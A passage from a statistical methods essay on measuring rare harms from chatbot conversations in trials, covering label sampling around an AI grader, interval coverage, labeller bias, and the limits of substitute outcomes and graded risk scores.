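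The developer does not know these standard deviations in advance. *Who Is the Regression About?* recommends a pilot of a few hundred flagged and unflagged records, followed by a larger second wave that uses Neyman's rule. A developer should not base the allocation only on how much the grader's labels vary, which is an option in the software library that *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes. A group that the grader never flags would show no variation and could get no labels, even though any harms in that group are ones the grader missed.

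Concentrating the labels where the model expects harm can also make the confidence intervals too narrow. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested several sampling methods on 142,404 card payments, of which 223 were fraudulent, a rate close to that of the harm in the example. With 2.5% of the payments labelled, 95% intervals from three model-guided methods covered the true rate only 63% to 82% of the time, compared with 92% for uniform sampling. Wu and colleagues suspect that the cause was the rarity of fraud, possibly made worse by frauds that the model confidently missed. The model had given 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%, so the guided methods could easily miss them, and a sample without them can give an estimate that is too low and an interval that is too narrow.

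The same could happen in the trial, where a sample of 2,300 unflagged users would contain no missed harm about 63% of the time. The usual formula would then treat the number of missed harms as exactly zero. The confidence interval has to allow for more, because by the rule of three, up to about 130 unflagged users in the arm could still have been harmed.

All these corrections treat the human label as the truth. Epping and Caplin (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, note that people tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Based on a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, they recommend giving labellers feedback on known cases where positives are more common, asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and recalibrating those probabilities afterwards. Sampling by flag also helps, because it raises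 the share of harms in the cases people read from 0.2% to about 3.5%. Labellers should see neither the user's arm nor the grader's verdict. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form showed the verdict, which may have made people more likely to agree with it.

### Commoner outcomes in place of the rare one

The developer could avoid much of this difficulty by measuring a more common outcome related to the serious harm. If 5% of users experience a milder harm, such as repeatedly losing sleep to late-night conversations, a trial needs only about 900 users per arm to detect a halving of that rate. About 83% of the same grader's flags would be correct, and a gap of 0.2 percentage points in specificity between arms would create a false difference equal to only 4% of the harm rate.

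Covariates also become useful again. If a tenth of users have a 30% risk of the milder harm and the rest have a risk of about 2%, a covariate that identifies the high-risk users gives an R² of about 0.15. R² could be higher for graded outcomes, because they vary between users and often have an earlier value to adjust for. With an R² of 0.3 or 0.4, rerandomization and the Lasso would work as they do for the reliance score.

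One option is a graded risk score like the 1-to-10 rating that Weilnhammer and colleagues used. They validated it in several ways:

- On selected conversations of known high or low risk, the grader ranked a high-risk one above a low-risk one about 98% of the time.
- Its scores for single replies had a correlation of 0.49 with those of individual clinicians, while two clinicians' scores for the same reply had a correlation of only 0.41.
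- For whole conversations, its agreement with one psychiatrist was 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

The grader is therefore about as good as a single clinician at judging a reply, which is a low standard because clinicians agree so little with each other. The conversations were also simulated, and the scores measure the chatbot's behaviour rather than effects on people. An intervention that changes the model's wording can bias a graded score just as it biases a yes-or-no label.

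Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026), argue that no analysis of transcripts can settle whether a user is at risk. Two people can write similar things in very different states of mind, and some of the patients at highest risk say the least. Harm can also develop through lost sleep or withdrawal from other people, even when no reply is unsafe. Morrin and colleagues propose asking users after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their view, how agitated they are and how strongly they want to continue, then tracking their sleep and behaviour.

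These answers would not depend on a grader, and the developer could ask the same questions before the trial to get a good covariate. But people in distress may not answer, and if the intervention affects who answers, the arms are no longer comparable.

An intervention's effect on a substitute outcome must also track its effect on the serious harm, and a correlation between the two outcomes is not enough. Suppose 4% of users with the milder harm go on to the serious one, and they account for all of the serious harm, which affects 2 in 1,000 users. If a safeguard halves the milder harm regardless of severity, it also halves the serious harm. But if it prevents only the mildest half of the cases, of which 1% would have become serious, the serious harm falls by just 12.5%. The trial would show the same reduction in the milder harm in both situations.

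Short-term measures can also mislead in the other direction. In the companionship trial, the extra sadness after a week of conversations did not indicate worse emotional health after four weeks.

*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) considers the related problem of using outcomes generated by a language model in place of real people's. Its framework requires an experiment that records both the substitute and the real outcome. For a rare harm, that experiment would have to be large enough to detect an effect on the harm itself, so the developer would still need the large trial that the substitute was meant to avoid. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run it once and use the result to justify smaller trials of similar safeguards, as long as the relationship between the substitute and the real outcome stays the same across safeguards and models.

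Morrin and colleagues suggest a cheaper step: linking transcripts, with users' consent, to health records of hospital admissions and self-harm. This could show whether a high risk score or a rise in certainty predicts serious harm, but not whether lowering the score prevents that harm, because an illness that the chatbot did not cause may produce both. Without evidence that improving a substitute outcome prevents harm, a trial that finds such an improvement supports a claim about that outcome only.
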